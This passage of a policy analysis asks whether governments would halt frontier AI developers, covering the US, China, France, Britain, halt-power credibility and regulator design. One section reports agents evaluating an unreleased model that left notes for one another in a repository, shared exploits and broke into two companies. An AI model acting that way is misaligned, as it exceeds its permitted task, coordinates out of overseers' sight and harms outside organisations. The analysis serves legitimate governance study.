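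Financial influence could explain the September refusal if it came from chip makers and investors, who stood to lose from a slowdown. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk all favoured one, so a government following their wishes should have agreed to it. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who considers the risks overblown, was giving an interview on 14 September when Trump phoned him, and the two agreed on the air that there was too much alarm about AI. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to concentrate power in Anthropic. The refusal suited chip makers and investors, but it also matched Trump's own opinions, so it does not prove that they influenced him.

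**Distrust of the companies' motives** fits both the June order, in which officials discounted Anthropic's assurance that the bypass was narrow, and the refusal of a waiver. Companies that ask for permission to restrict competition usually profit from it, so officials had good reason to suspect a profit motive. The agreement among so many rivals may have increased that suspicion, because a cartel also depends on agreement among competitors.

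However, a government that distrusted the companies but believed in the danger could have set the limits itself, after hearing from people with nothing to gain. Heck's proposed law, under which officials would decide which models to block, was closer to that than the waiver was. The administration wanted neither the law nor the waiver, so distrust can explain only part of the refusal.

**Disbelief in the risk** explains much of the remaining gap, provided the disbelief is in rogue AI and not in hacking. Officials took the danger of hacking seriously enough in June to stop two models. Trump's hoax posts were about AI taking over the world and robots marching into cities. Someone who fears foreign hackers but dismisses rogue machines would issue the June order and refuse the September request. The same person might leave the July break-ins to OpenAI, since no human attacker had tried to enter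 either company.

By November Trump was more willing to talk about dangers but still opposed strong regulation, which counts against disbelief as the whole explanation for the September refusal. Disbelief may have made the refusal ruder and more complete, while other reasons kept it in place. It is also possible that only his words changed after the midterm elections.

### How much national security explains

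Reliance on the companies explains very little of the September refusal, because the military would have kept every model it had and a slowdown would only have delayed better ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in August that the Pentagon, the CIA and the NSA had already spent billions on AI. But when Stanley objected to a slowdown, he spoke of disarmament, which is a concern about what a rival will do.

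The companies' bargaining power explains the refusal even less well. If it had been the main influence in September, the government would have given its suppliers the slowdown they wanted. According to Tucker, some technology companies were pitching ideas to the government in August to keep getting federal contracts, which suggests that they were the ones worried about losing the relationship.

The race with China explains much more. Trump and Stanley both cited it in September, and a Pentagon official had done so in 2023, under another president and before the military depended on frontier models. In November, Trump said that he did not mind guardrails as long as America did not fall far behind. The argument is probably more than an excuse, since officials have kept using it as their other opinions changed.

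The wish to keep the lead over China still leaves a good deal unexplained. A government that cared above all about the lead should have welcomed Heck's request to stop sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would have slowed China without touching American research. Instead, the administration had loosened some of its chip controls that spring. A government with that priority should also have shown interest in Amodei's proposal to negotiate limits with Beijing, especially as Xi Jinping was due at the White House the following week. Trump had a chance to ask whether China would accept such limits, but there is no public sign that he did.

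A firm Chinese offer to accept limits that inspectors could verify would help show which explanation is right. If the race is the main obstacle, the administration would be expected to take the offer seriously and might then give American companies their waiver. If free-market conviction or the stock market matters more, the administration would find another reason to refuse.

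## Whether other governments would halt their own developers

Almost all of this evidence comes from the United States, and most of it from one administration with strong opinions about one company. Other governments have different powers and different relationships with developers. China has several frontier developers, France has a company it hopes will become a frontier developer, and Britain mostly tests models trained by foreign companies.

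| Country | Power to halt a developer | Security services' reliance on a domestic developer | Past action against a prized company |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Very broad | Growing, but the army can run open models without the developer | Ant Group in 2020, Didi in 2021 |
| France | Mostly in the hands of the European Commission | Early, under a three-year agreement with Mistral | None against an AI developer |
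| United Kingdom | Little over training, which mostly takes place abroad | Low, since the leading models are American | No comparable case |

### Ant Group and Didi

In November 2020 the Chinese payments and lending company Ant Group was two days away from the largest share sale in history. Investors expected to value it at about $310 billion, more than any of China's four big state-owned banks (McGregor, 2020, *China's markets welcome homegrown tech*). Ant planned to raise $37 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, bypassing American markets at a time when Beijing had made technological self-sufficiency a strategic priority (Fortune, 2020). The Shanghai exchange then suspended the sale, saying that Ant might not meet its requirements. Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly attacked China's financial regulators and banks shortly before. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported that President Xi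 Jinping had made the decision himself, according to NDTV.

The ride-hailing company Didi raised about $4.4 billion in its New York listing on 30 June 2021. Two days later Chinese regulators opened a national-security review of its data practices and stopped it from registering new users, and on 4 July they told app stores to remove its main app, according to China Briefing's *China Removes Didi from App Stores*. Didi had listed even though the regulator had urged it to wait, according to sources cited by Reuters (2022). The company had to leave the New York exchange within a year. In July 2022 the regulator fined it 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and fined its chairman and its president a million yuan each, according to DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (2022).

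The Chinese state can stop a prized company within days, and its leaders will accept a large economic cost to do it. The Didi case alone made foreign investors wary of the whole Chinese technology sector.

Both cases are weaker evidence about AI. Neither company was an important military supplier, as far as the public record shows, and no foreign rival would have gained a strategic lead from a pause in ride-hailing. The orders were also narrower than a full halt. Ant lost a share sale but kept its payment business, and Didi could still serve its existing customers.

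Ma had criticised the regulators and Didi had ignored them, much as Anthropic had refused the White House's request in June 2026. These governments seem quick to punish a favoured company that defies them. A developer that obeys officials but trains a dangerous model is a harder test, which China has not yet had to face in public.

### The Chinese army's use of DeepSeek

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of Chinese procurement documents from a six-month period for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one military request for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. Using domestic models also suits Beijing's policy of "algorithmic sovereignty", or depending less on Western technology,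 according to The Jerusalem Post.

These documents provide little evidence about reliance. The procurement platform carries around 25,000 notices a day, and a request for a tool doesn't prove that anyone has built it or depends on it. Some pilot projects are under way, though, and Cheung and Lau report that Chinese military experts see DeepSeek as an evolving architecture that could eventually run through the whole chain of command, communications and intelligence. Officers who plan on that basis are counting on better versions of the model.

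The Pentagon could use Claude only with Anthropic's cooperation. Most Chinese developers, however, publish their model weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. If the Chinese army has copied a model's weights, it can keep running the model even if the government shuts down the company that trained it. Halting DeepSeek would therefore deprive the army of future models, but not necessarily of any function it already has.

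Open weights also make a deployment halt nearly useless once a model is released. By March 2026, users had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the Hugging Face platform, and no regulator could recall them all. Beijing would have to act before release or stop training, and either would mean giving up the wide adoption it values. Luong finds that wide adoption of Chinese models leads to improvements, which then attract more users.

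### Why party control doesn't settle the matter

A Chinese leader who wanted to halt a developer would face fewer obstacles than an American president. The company could hardly expect a judge to suspend the order, as Judge Lin did for Anthropic, and no legislature would hold hostile hearings. If the report about Ant is right, Xi could also overrule any ministry that objected to losing a tool it needed.

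But Xi would first have to want a halt, and the Party's control over information may make that less likely. In the United States, much of the pressure for restraint has come from company employees, state legislators and rival firms. Chinese employees who feared their own company's model would take a much greater risk by speaking out than the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" did, and an official who warned the leadership would be questioning its policy. Warnings might therefore reach Xi late or softened.

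Chinese leaders have their own reasons to fear a model that escapes human control. But they would probably not order a halt over a model that obeyed its Chinese users and helped criminals break into foreign companies, even if foreign governments thought a halt was obviously justified.

China's recent proposals suggest it is more interested in keeping control of AI than in stopping it. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through websites and apps. It would also simplify licensing for open-source exports. The June order against Anthropic did nearly the opposite by stopping foreigners from using a model that stayed on American servers.

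The following month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Those standards could cover training, which would give the government a clearer legal basis for halting it, though the Ant case suggests the leadership hardly needs one.

### China's answer to the September appeal

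Within two days of Amodei's call for a slowdown, Chinese officials and state media had rejected it. The state-backed *Global Times* called his proposal a "Cold War playbook" and said its true aim was to hold back Chinese AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a news report, quoted an expert who found Amodei's remarks about China "hostile" and "groundless".

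Amodei's essay gave Beijing an easy reason to refuse, because it also asked Washington for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation by Chinese companies. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would wonder what cooperation on safety could look like with a country that was also restricting China's access to computing power (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

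The replies are therefore poor evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer without chip controls. The *Global Times* editorial warned that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control". The head of China's Ministry of State Security had also recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. The American order of June came from the security side of government, and a Chinese one might too. But neither the editorial nor the minister proposed that Chinese developers slow down, and nor did the *Qiushi* essay that followed in November.

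### France and Mistral

The French government has already tried to protect Mistral, a Paris developer of language models, from binding regulation. In November 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral was then about seven months old, and one of its advisers was Cédric O, a former French digital minister. The three governments mostly failed, as the deal reached that December imposed binding duties on the developers of such models, with extra duties for the most capable, though it partly exempted open ones. President Emmanuel Macron complained afterwards that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce.

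Military reliance can't explain the French position in 2023, because the armed forces did not sign their agreement with Mistral until two years later. The wish not to fall behind came before military reliance, as it did when the Pentagon dismissed a pause that year.

The agreement lets the French armed forces and several related bodies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, use Mistral's models, software and services, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). It runs for three years from December 2025 and should help with staff work, data analysis and operational decisions, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. Little public evidence yet shows how much the forces use the models.

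The ministry's defence AI agency oversees the agreement. France created the agency in 2024 to master the technology and avoid depending on other nations (Airbus, 2025). That second goal makes Mistral harder to replace. American companies sell better models, but a French minister who had just halted Mistral would not want to give them its work.

The European Commission has the clearest power to stop Mistral. Since August 2026 it has been able, under the AI Act, to ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and to fine a developer that refuses. This power covers models on the market, so it is much better suited to halting deployment than training. The Act exempts systems used only for military or national-security purposes, so the French army could probably keep its versions of Mistral's models.

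In theory, this division of powers suits a halt unusually well, because the officials who could order one do not use Mistral for defence and the army that does would lose little. But the Commission has its own reasons to protect European developers. In June 2026 it published a plan for technological sovereignty that envisages about €422 billion of investment over a decade, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU has also delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses by 16 months. Those rules concern uses such as hiring rather than frontier models, but the delay shows that opinion in Brussels has been moving towards lighter regulation.

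A halt triggered by dangerous abilities would probably affect American models before Mistral's weaker ones. The Commission would then have to cut Europeans off from the same kind of models that European politicians were alarmed to lose in June.

### Europe's answer to the September appeal

European governments responded to the appeal by saying that halting AI was not an option (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). The French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said the leaders wanted to stay in first place by making everyone behind them slow down. Germany's digital ministry considered stopping AI development unrealistic because Europe needed digital sovereignty. Loeve, Howcroft and Ersen (2026) report both comments in *Europe’s AI firms, playing catch-up, challenge US calls for slowdown*.

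Mistral similarly accused established companies of seeking rules that favoured them. It may have expected the limits to apply to its own models too, or expected the leaders to write them, since a company that is behind should otherwise gain when the leaders slow down. Ben Brooks of the German developer Black Forest Labs feared "arbitrary thresholds" that would discourage open models near the frontier. If the limits applied only to companies with far more computing power than Mistral has, Lescure's objection would mostly disappear.

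Not everyone in Europe objected. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wanted to speed up but supported Amodei's proposal for independent evaluators inside the companies. Two weeks after the appeal, European executives at Anthropic and Microsoft, both American companies, backed a slowdown, according to Forsdick (2026), in *‘Our industry sees the risks and is concerned’*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, notes that Europe had already made much of what Amodei wanted law in August 2025. European officials may therefore accept oversight of developers but reject a slowdown, much as they did in 2023 when they adopted rules that France had opposed.

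### The United Kingdom

Britain can probably recognise a dangerous model as well as any government, but it can do little to stop one. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models and, with its American counterpart, published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models did so six or seven times.

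Moonshot had released the model a week before and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. If the testers had found something catastrophic, Beijing would still have had four days to order Moonshot to keep the weights private. No other government could have given that order.

The British government has little more control over American developers. It signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, and it could probably restrict what they sell in Britain, but both train their models mainly in the United States. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters and many of its researchers are in London, but its parent company is American and could move the work.

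The institute also depends largely on developers for early access to their models. If British ministers began to ban models because of its findings, companies might stop sharing models before release. The government would then have fewer test results to use in deciding whether to halt a model.

British ministers have shown more interest in getting models than in stopping them. After the June shutdown, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability "the central question for our national security and defence". Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of building its own AI. Britain's cybersecurity agency thinks defenders must adopt AI at least as quickly as attackers do. A British government that found a dangerous flaw in an American model would probably warn Washington and the company, and hope one of them acted.

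### States without a frontier developer

Most governments have no frontier AI developer to halt. According to figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI and produce all fifty top-ranked models. Woodward and Rogoyski call the rest "dependent states", since foreign companies and governments decide whether those countries keep their access.

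The June order made this dependence obvious. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) describes how politicians from rival French parties and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders all demanded AI that Europe controlled. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify". Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* reports that France announced it would replace the American data company Palantir with a domestic supplier, citing the shutdown as a reason.

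Macron tried to get an exemption. At the G7 summit on 17 June, he discussed with other leaders and AI executives how "trusted partners" abroad could use the most advanced models (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026)). The list Lutnick approved nine days later contained only American institutions.

Governments that rely on an ally's AI model have good reason to oppose a halt to its deployment. The country that orders the halt can exempt its own agencies, while its allies lose the model without having had any say. Their attackers may lose much less, because they can use open-weight or stolen models. For example, a hospital in Manchester could lose the tool that finds flaws in its software while a criminal group keeps one almost as good.

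A training halt should suit them much better, since they would lose no existing model and would have time to catch up. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, after a two-year halt, a country could match today's frontier with an eighth of the computing power it needs now. The reduction would probably be smaller, because the halted companies do much of the research that makes training more efficient.

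Dependent states also bear part of the risk of frontier AI but receive little of the profit and none of the military lead. A model that escaped from a laboratory in California could damage computers in Kenya as easily as computers in the United States. On these grounds, dependent states ought to be the strongest supporters of a mutual training halt.

Most other governments have so far asked for access to AI rather than a halt. In more than 1,500 written submissions before a United Nations meeting on AI in July 2026, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building as the top priority, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Tanner and colleagues. That summer, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement favouring AI growth, and 29 signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. A government that hopes to get chips or models from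 the United States or China has a reason not to ask either country to halt its developers.

Halts that look like national favouritism may also increase the number of developers that would need to be halted. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI with the American GPS satellites. The United States kept the ability to deny the signal to others, so Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though most of Europe was allied with Washington. Few countries could afford to do the same with frontier AI, because the cost of training a leading model has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Many more could afford to run open-weight models on their own computers, which Woodward and Rogoyski estimate would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Washington and Beijing could not shut down those copies with a later order.

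A few states without a frontier developer have some power over training. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Taiwanese factories make most of the chips that frontier developers use. The Netherlands or Taiwan could slow future training in both America and China by stopping these exports, but only after months or years, because developers would keep the chips they already had. The Netherlands and Taiwan also rely on the United States for their defence, so they would find it very hard to cut off American companies without Washington's consent.

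## What a halt power is worth if officials do not want to use it

Governments with a frontier developer of their own can usually find a legal way to stop it, but most would rather not. The power may still be useful, because developers make their plans long before officials decide whether to use it. A company might spend heavily on safety to avoid a halt order, even if no official ever wanted to issue one.

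A halt power is credible if developers expect officials to use it against them when the trigger occurs, whatever the officials really intend. Companies that expect the Commerce Secretary to act on a failed safety test will prepare for the test more carefully, even if he would not in fact act. If they wrongly believe he is bluffing, they won't take that extra care, and he may have to halt a model that a credible threat would have made safer.

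### Why a developer might doubt the threat

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling examined threats that would also hurt whoever carried them out. A father who threatens to turn the car round and cancel the family holiday would lose his own holiday too, and children who realise this keep fighting. Schelling's remedy was to make backing down damaging or impossible in advance. He also argued that a threat can work without being certain to be carried out, because people will often make an effort to avoid a small chance of something terrible.

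Officials who carried out a threat to halt a frontier developer would lose a model their agencies use, some economic growth, or part of the lead over China. The developer knows this, so it may doubt that they would follow through.

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott found a similar weakness in promises that a government sincerely means. Their 1977 paper *Rules Rather than Discretion* gives the example of a flood plain where nobody ought to build. The government wants people to believe that it will never pay for dams there. But builders can foresee that once houses are standing, the government will prefer to protect them, so they build and the government pays for the dams. The promise fails even though nobody is corrupt or weak-willed, because builders expect the government to do what seems best at each moment.

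A government could similarly announce that it will stop any model that fails a certain test. By the time a model fails, the military may be using it to choose targets, and pension funds may own the developer's shares. Officials would then reconsider the halt and might prefer to let the model run. A developer that expects this has a reason to become hard to replace as quickly as it can. A defence contract could therefore be worth much more to the company than the modest sums the Pentagon pays, although there is no public evidence that any company signed one to protect itself from a halt.

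### How a rarely used power can still change a developer's plans

Suppose that a precaution, such as several more months of testing, costs a developer $1 billion and removes any risk of a halt. A halt would cost it $10 billion. A developer that cares only about money takes the precaution if

q × H > c

where q is the chance of a halt without the precaution, H is the loss from a halt and c is the cost of the precaution. With these numbers, q only has to exceed 10 per cent. Officials who would go through with a halt in one case out of eight could therefore make the company behave as if they always would.

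A long record without halts is poor evidence of whether a halt power works. There could be no halts because every developer takes the precaution, or because officials are unwilling to use the power and developers ignore it. Better evidence would be a developer doing something expensive that it would not have done without the halt power.

The loss from a real halt varies widely. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns about $3.4 billion in 18 days, and it lost less than that under the June order because its older models stayed on sale. A year without training could cost far more for a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing commitments. If the loss were $100 billion, a 1 per cent chance of a halt would justify the same precaution. But officials are least willing to order the halts that would frighten developers most.

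The example assumes that a careful developer will not be halted. In practice, officials may halt a company for other reasons, or leave it alone no matter what it does. The benefit of the precaution is then how much it reduces the chance of a halt, multiplied by the loss from a halt. These figures are again invented.

| Developer | Chance of a halt without the precaution | Chance with it | Expected saving | Worth $1 billion? |
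|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indispensable to the security agencies | 2% | 0% | $0.2 billion | No |
| Replaceable and on normal terms with officials | 15% | 2% | $1.3 billion | Yes |
| Disliked by officials | 40% | 35% | $0.5 billion | No |

The indispensable company skips the precaution because it feels safe from a halt. The disliked company has much more to fear, but it also skips the precaution because officials would probably halt it anyway. If a public show of loyalty cost it $200 million and cut the chance of a halt from 40 to 15 per cent, it would save $2.5 billion in expected losses, so it would spend its money on pleasing officials. If officials halted companies only after failed tests, the same fear would make it the most careful of the three.

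### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after the order against Anthropic, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI first released the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It shared partner names with the government and received feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

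OpenAI did not want this. In a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, Altman called it bad news and said it replaced "the open access launch we were planning on". The company's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, added that such a process should not become "the long-term default". So OpenAI changed its plans without an order, which is the effect a credible halt power should have.

Companies may be careful with a model that is good at hacking partly because they fear Anthropic's fate, but they also have other reasons, including lawsuits and their reputations. Anthropic restricted its own Mythos model in April, before any American official had halted a model. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. There is also evidence for the role of fear. The Information described a "new normal" for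 releases after the administration's dispute with Anthropic, and the Center for American Progress considers the June order an "implicit threat" to every later frontier model.

Fear of the government seems to have influenced AI companies even before the June order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported in May that the leading companies were cooperating with the White House partly "to avoid more draconian steps". This is the closest example of a power having an effect without ever being used. But the White House was already considering an executive order on vetting models, so the companies may have feared new rules more than any existing statute.

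Complying also cost OpenAI little, because the administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, 12 days after the preview began. If the delay cost OpenAI $100 million and a halt would have cost $10 billion, a 1 per cent chance of a halt was enough to justify waiting. Lutnick had just halted a competitor, so OpenAI could hardly have put the chance any lower. We can't tell from its decision whether it would have given up something worth billions.

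### Gold Eagle and the August framework

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to pool, rank and coordinate fixes for software flaws in critical infrastructure (Stanciuc, 2026). According to Quartz, CNBC reported that the program would go further and require companies to get Washington's approval before giving any partner access to a new model. That would take the choice away from Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI group. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases and said that decisions on them "rest entirely with the companies".

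If CNBC was right, Gold Eagle gives officials a form of control they have little reason to avoid using. Choosing who gets a model first takes nothing away from the security agencies and may give them access sooner.

On 4 August officials met staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to go over a finished framework for reviewing models before release. Developers can volunteer a model for up to 30 days of review. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, so a developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's weights.

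The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calling the secrecy "baffling".

The reviewers come mostly from the security side of government. The June executive order assigned the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a classified test of models' hacking ability. It gave no role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had tested models since the Biden administration, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The NSA uses frontier models itself, and its director decides which models the framework covers.

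On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments are "morally binding" and centre on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Anthropic and OpenAI had offered to let in outside evaluators two weeks earlier, so the accord is weak evidence that the companies gave up anything out of fear, though government pressure may have persuaded some of them to sign.

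### Whether this is licensing in all but name

The Center for American Progress argues that the President now acts as a licensing authority, deciding what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, calls this an "informal" licensing regime, and Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls it a "backdoor" one (Roytburg and Nolan).

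For the leading closed models, this seems broadly right. OpenAI waited for permission before it launched GPT-5.6 to everyone. But under an ordinary licensing law, launching without permission would be an offence. Under the current arrangement, nobody knows what would happen if a company on good terms with the administration launched anyway. It would probably depend on the company and on what officials feared at the time.

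That uncertainty makes it harder for developers to know how to avoid government action against them. Both of the government's major actions against Anthropic followed a refusal, and the Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of both. Agreeing with officials meant accepting fewer restrictions on a model in February and more in June. A developer that wants to avoid conflict with the government will conclude that it should do whatever officials ask, which improves safety only when officials ask for safer models.

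The Center for American Progress imagines worse uses of the same power. An administration could give a new model to the Republican National Committee before an election but withhold it from the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while clearing a rival's in which the President's family had invested. There is no evidence that the administration has done either. But the criteria are secret and there is no appeal, so a company treated this way would struggle to prove it. By September, outsiders were unsure even who belonged to the "trusted partner" programme, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

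There is a case for keeping the rules vague. A company that knows exactly what would trigger a halt can stop just short of it, while one that doesn't may leave a wider margin, much as Schelling's argument about uncertain threats suggests. This only works if leaving a wider margin makes a halt less likely. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a control with technical parameters, so that all developers would understand which thresholds concern the government. Developers could then protect themselves from a halt by making safer models.

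### Whether any of it reaches training

The arrangements made since June concern the release of models. In *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) reports that officials asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible instead of early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). By the time reviewers see a model, the developer has built it, tested it and perhaps used it internally for months.

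A review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent OpenAI's July break-ins. Two of the company's researchers traced the incident back to early May, according to Nolan's summary of their talk at a security conference. Agents evaluating an unreleased model had trouble with their tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided up the work.

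One reported provision does restrict how companies use a model internally. During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit employees' access. A developer that uses its newest model to help build the next one would lose some of that help for up to a month. This might slow research slightly, but the developer could keep training with its other models and could delay submitting the new one until it had finished using it for research.

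OpenAI's August slowdown of GPT-6 Astra is harder to interpret. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers to a pause that month after the model triggered safety protocols. The phased release began on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). Fear of a government order might have contributed to the pause, but OpenAI had its own reasons for caution after its agents broke into two companies. No public evidence shows that any official threatened a training halt.

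### The case that an unwanted power is worth nothing

People who want a pause mechanism often expect the state to enforce promises that companies cannot enforce against each other. Those promises are credible only to the extent that the government is willing to halt the company it needs most. Suppose three developers agree to stop training if any model passes a danger threshold, and the government undertakes to halt any company that breaks the agreement. Officials would readily halt two of them but would hesitate to halt the third, because it supplies the model in the Pentagon's targeting software. The third company can therefore keep training without much fear, and the other two know this, so they have little reason to stop.

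Developers also update their expectations when officials do nothing. Whatever their reasons, officials issued no public order after the July break-ins, and every developer could see that the break-ins were more serious than the incident behind the June order. The same month, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models, David Sacks called its performance "concerning" and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race" (Quartz). A developer could reasonably infer that pressure against halts would grow as China caught up.

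A halt power that officials do not want to use may even do harm. If voters and legislators believe that the government can step in whenever it needs to, they may not press for a better arrangement. President Trump cited the government's existing powers when he dismissed the September appeal. The heads of the leading developers do not seem to think those powers are enough. By July, Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis had each proposed a new body that could limit access to dangerous models, according to Axios.

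The flood-plain problem also gets worse with time, because a halt becomes more disruptive as agencies connect more systems to frontier models. A government that is reluctant now will probably be more reluctant in two years, unless it makes its suppliers easier to replace or becomes much more frightened.

### The case that it is worth something

Officials who would never order a long halt can still use the possibility of one to get smaller concessions. Anthropic's promises at the end of the June dispute and OpenAI's limited release are examples. Such steps reduce some risks and can give officials more information about the models, which makes them more likely to notice a trigger.

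The power also remains after officials who dislike using it leave office. The Center for American Progress distrusts the Trump administration's motives, but accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos. If Congress and the courts leave the export-control law intact, a president who takes office in January 2029 would inherit both the law and an example of how to use it. Developers that expect to be in business by then have some reason to care what that president might do. But the leading companies release new models every few months, so a president willing to use the power could take office many model generations too late.

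The strongest argument for keeping a halt power that officials do not want to use is that a disaster could change their minds overnight. The June order took about a day, and Congress could not write and pass a law that quickly even if it agreed on one. If an AI system brought down hospitals or a payment network, officials who already had the power could act while the damage was still spreading. Developers know this, so even a company that does not expect today's officials to halt it has a reason to avoid causing such an accident.

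This argument depends on a disaster that is bad enough to change opinion but leaves time to act. The July break-ins were apparently too mild to change it. If a system had escaped onto thousands of computers, an order to its developer might not stop it, because the developer would no longer control it. The public would also be angry first at the model that caused the damage. Officials could easily withdraw that model, but they would find it much harder to explain why every company should stop training models that had not yet hurt anyone.

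An official who has never planned a training halt could also mishandle one. To stop a large training run and make sure it stays stopped, the government would have to find out which data centres the developer uses and tell a forbidden run from ordinary customer work on the same chips. Reviewing finished models for a month before release gives officials little practice at either task.

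## Ways to make a halt depend less on political will

Before signing a halt order, a Commerce Secretary who sits in cabinet with the Defense Secretary will usually hear what the Pentagon would lose. Some reformers want to take the decision away from such officials, or to write the law so that a model stops unless someone acts to keep it running. Others would leave the decision with them but make a halt less disruptive. Each proposal weakens the government's reliance on the companies, the argument that a halt would lose the AI race, or officials' discretion, but none removes all three.

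### A regulator that does not use the models

The United States once had an agency that both needed nuclear technology and regulated it. The Atomic Energy Commission made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and licensed civilian reactors. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which neither builds weapons nor sells electricity. In March 1979 the new commission ordered five reactors to shut down because of an error in calculating how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. It did so even though the error had hurt nobody and the country was worried about its energy supply.

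Rasser proposes an AI agency that would review each frontier model for 30 days before release. If someone credibly warned of an acute threat, the agency would check the claim within 72 hours. It could then issue a temporary order, which it would have to justify in writing within 30 days. Less serious problems would get milder remedies, so a developer whose model had a narrow bypass might only have to patch it and monitor the model.

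The agency would grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* also proposes as the main federal body for frontier safety. The centre has only about 30 staff, and the Commerce Secretary can dismiss its leaders at will. Rasser would give the new agency's leaders fixed terms and protect its budget.

A regulator that uses no models for targeting or espionage loses nothing by halting one. But the agency Rasser proposes would borrow staff from the National Security Agency, which does use models for these purposes. An acute national-security threat would also lead to "interagency escalation", which would probably bring in the Defense Department in the cases where a halt is most likely. Separating the regulator from the agencies that use models also does little to counter the argument that a halt would let China get ahead, because regulators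 can share the military's fear of China.

Fixed terms don't guarantee independence either. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to approve reactors faster, and in June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of its commissioners, years before Hanson's term was due to end.

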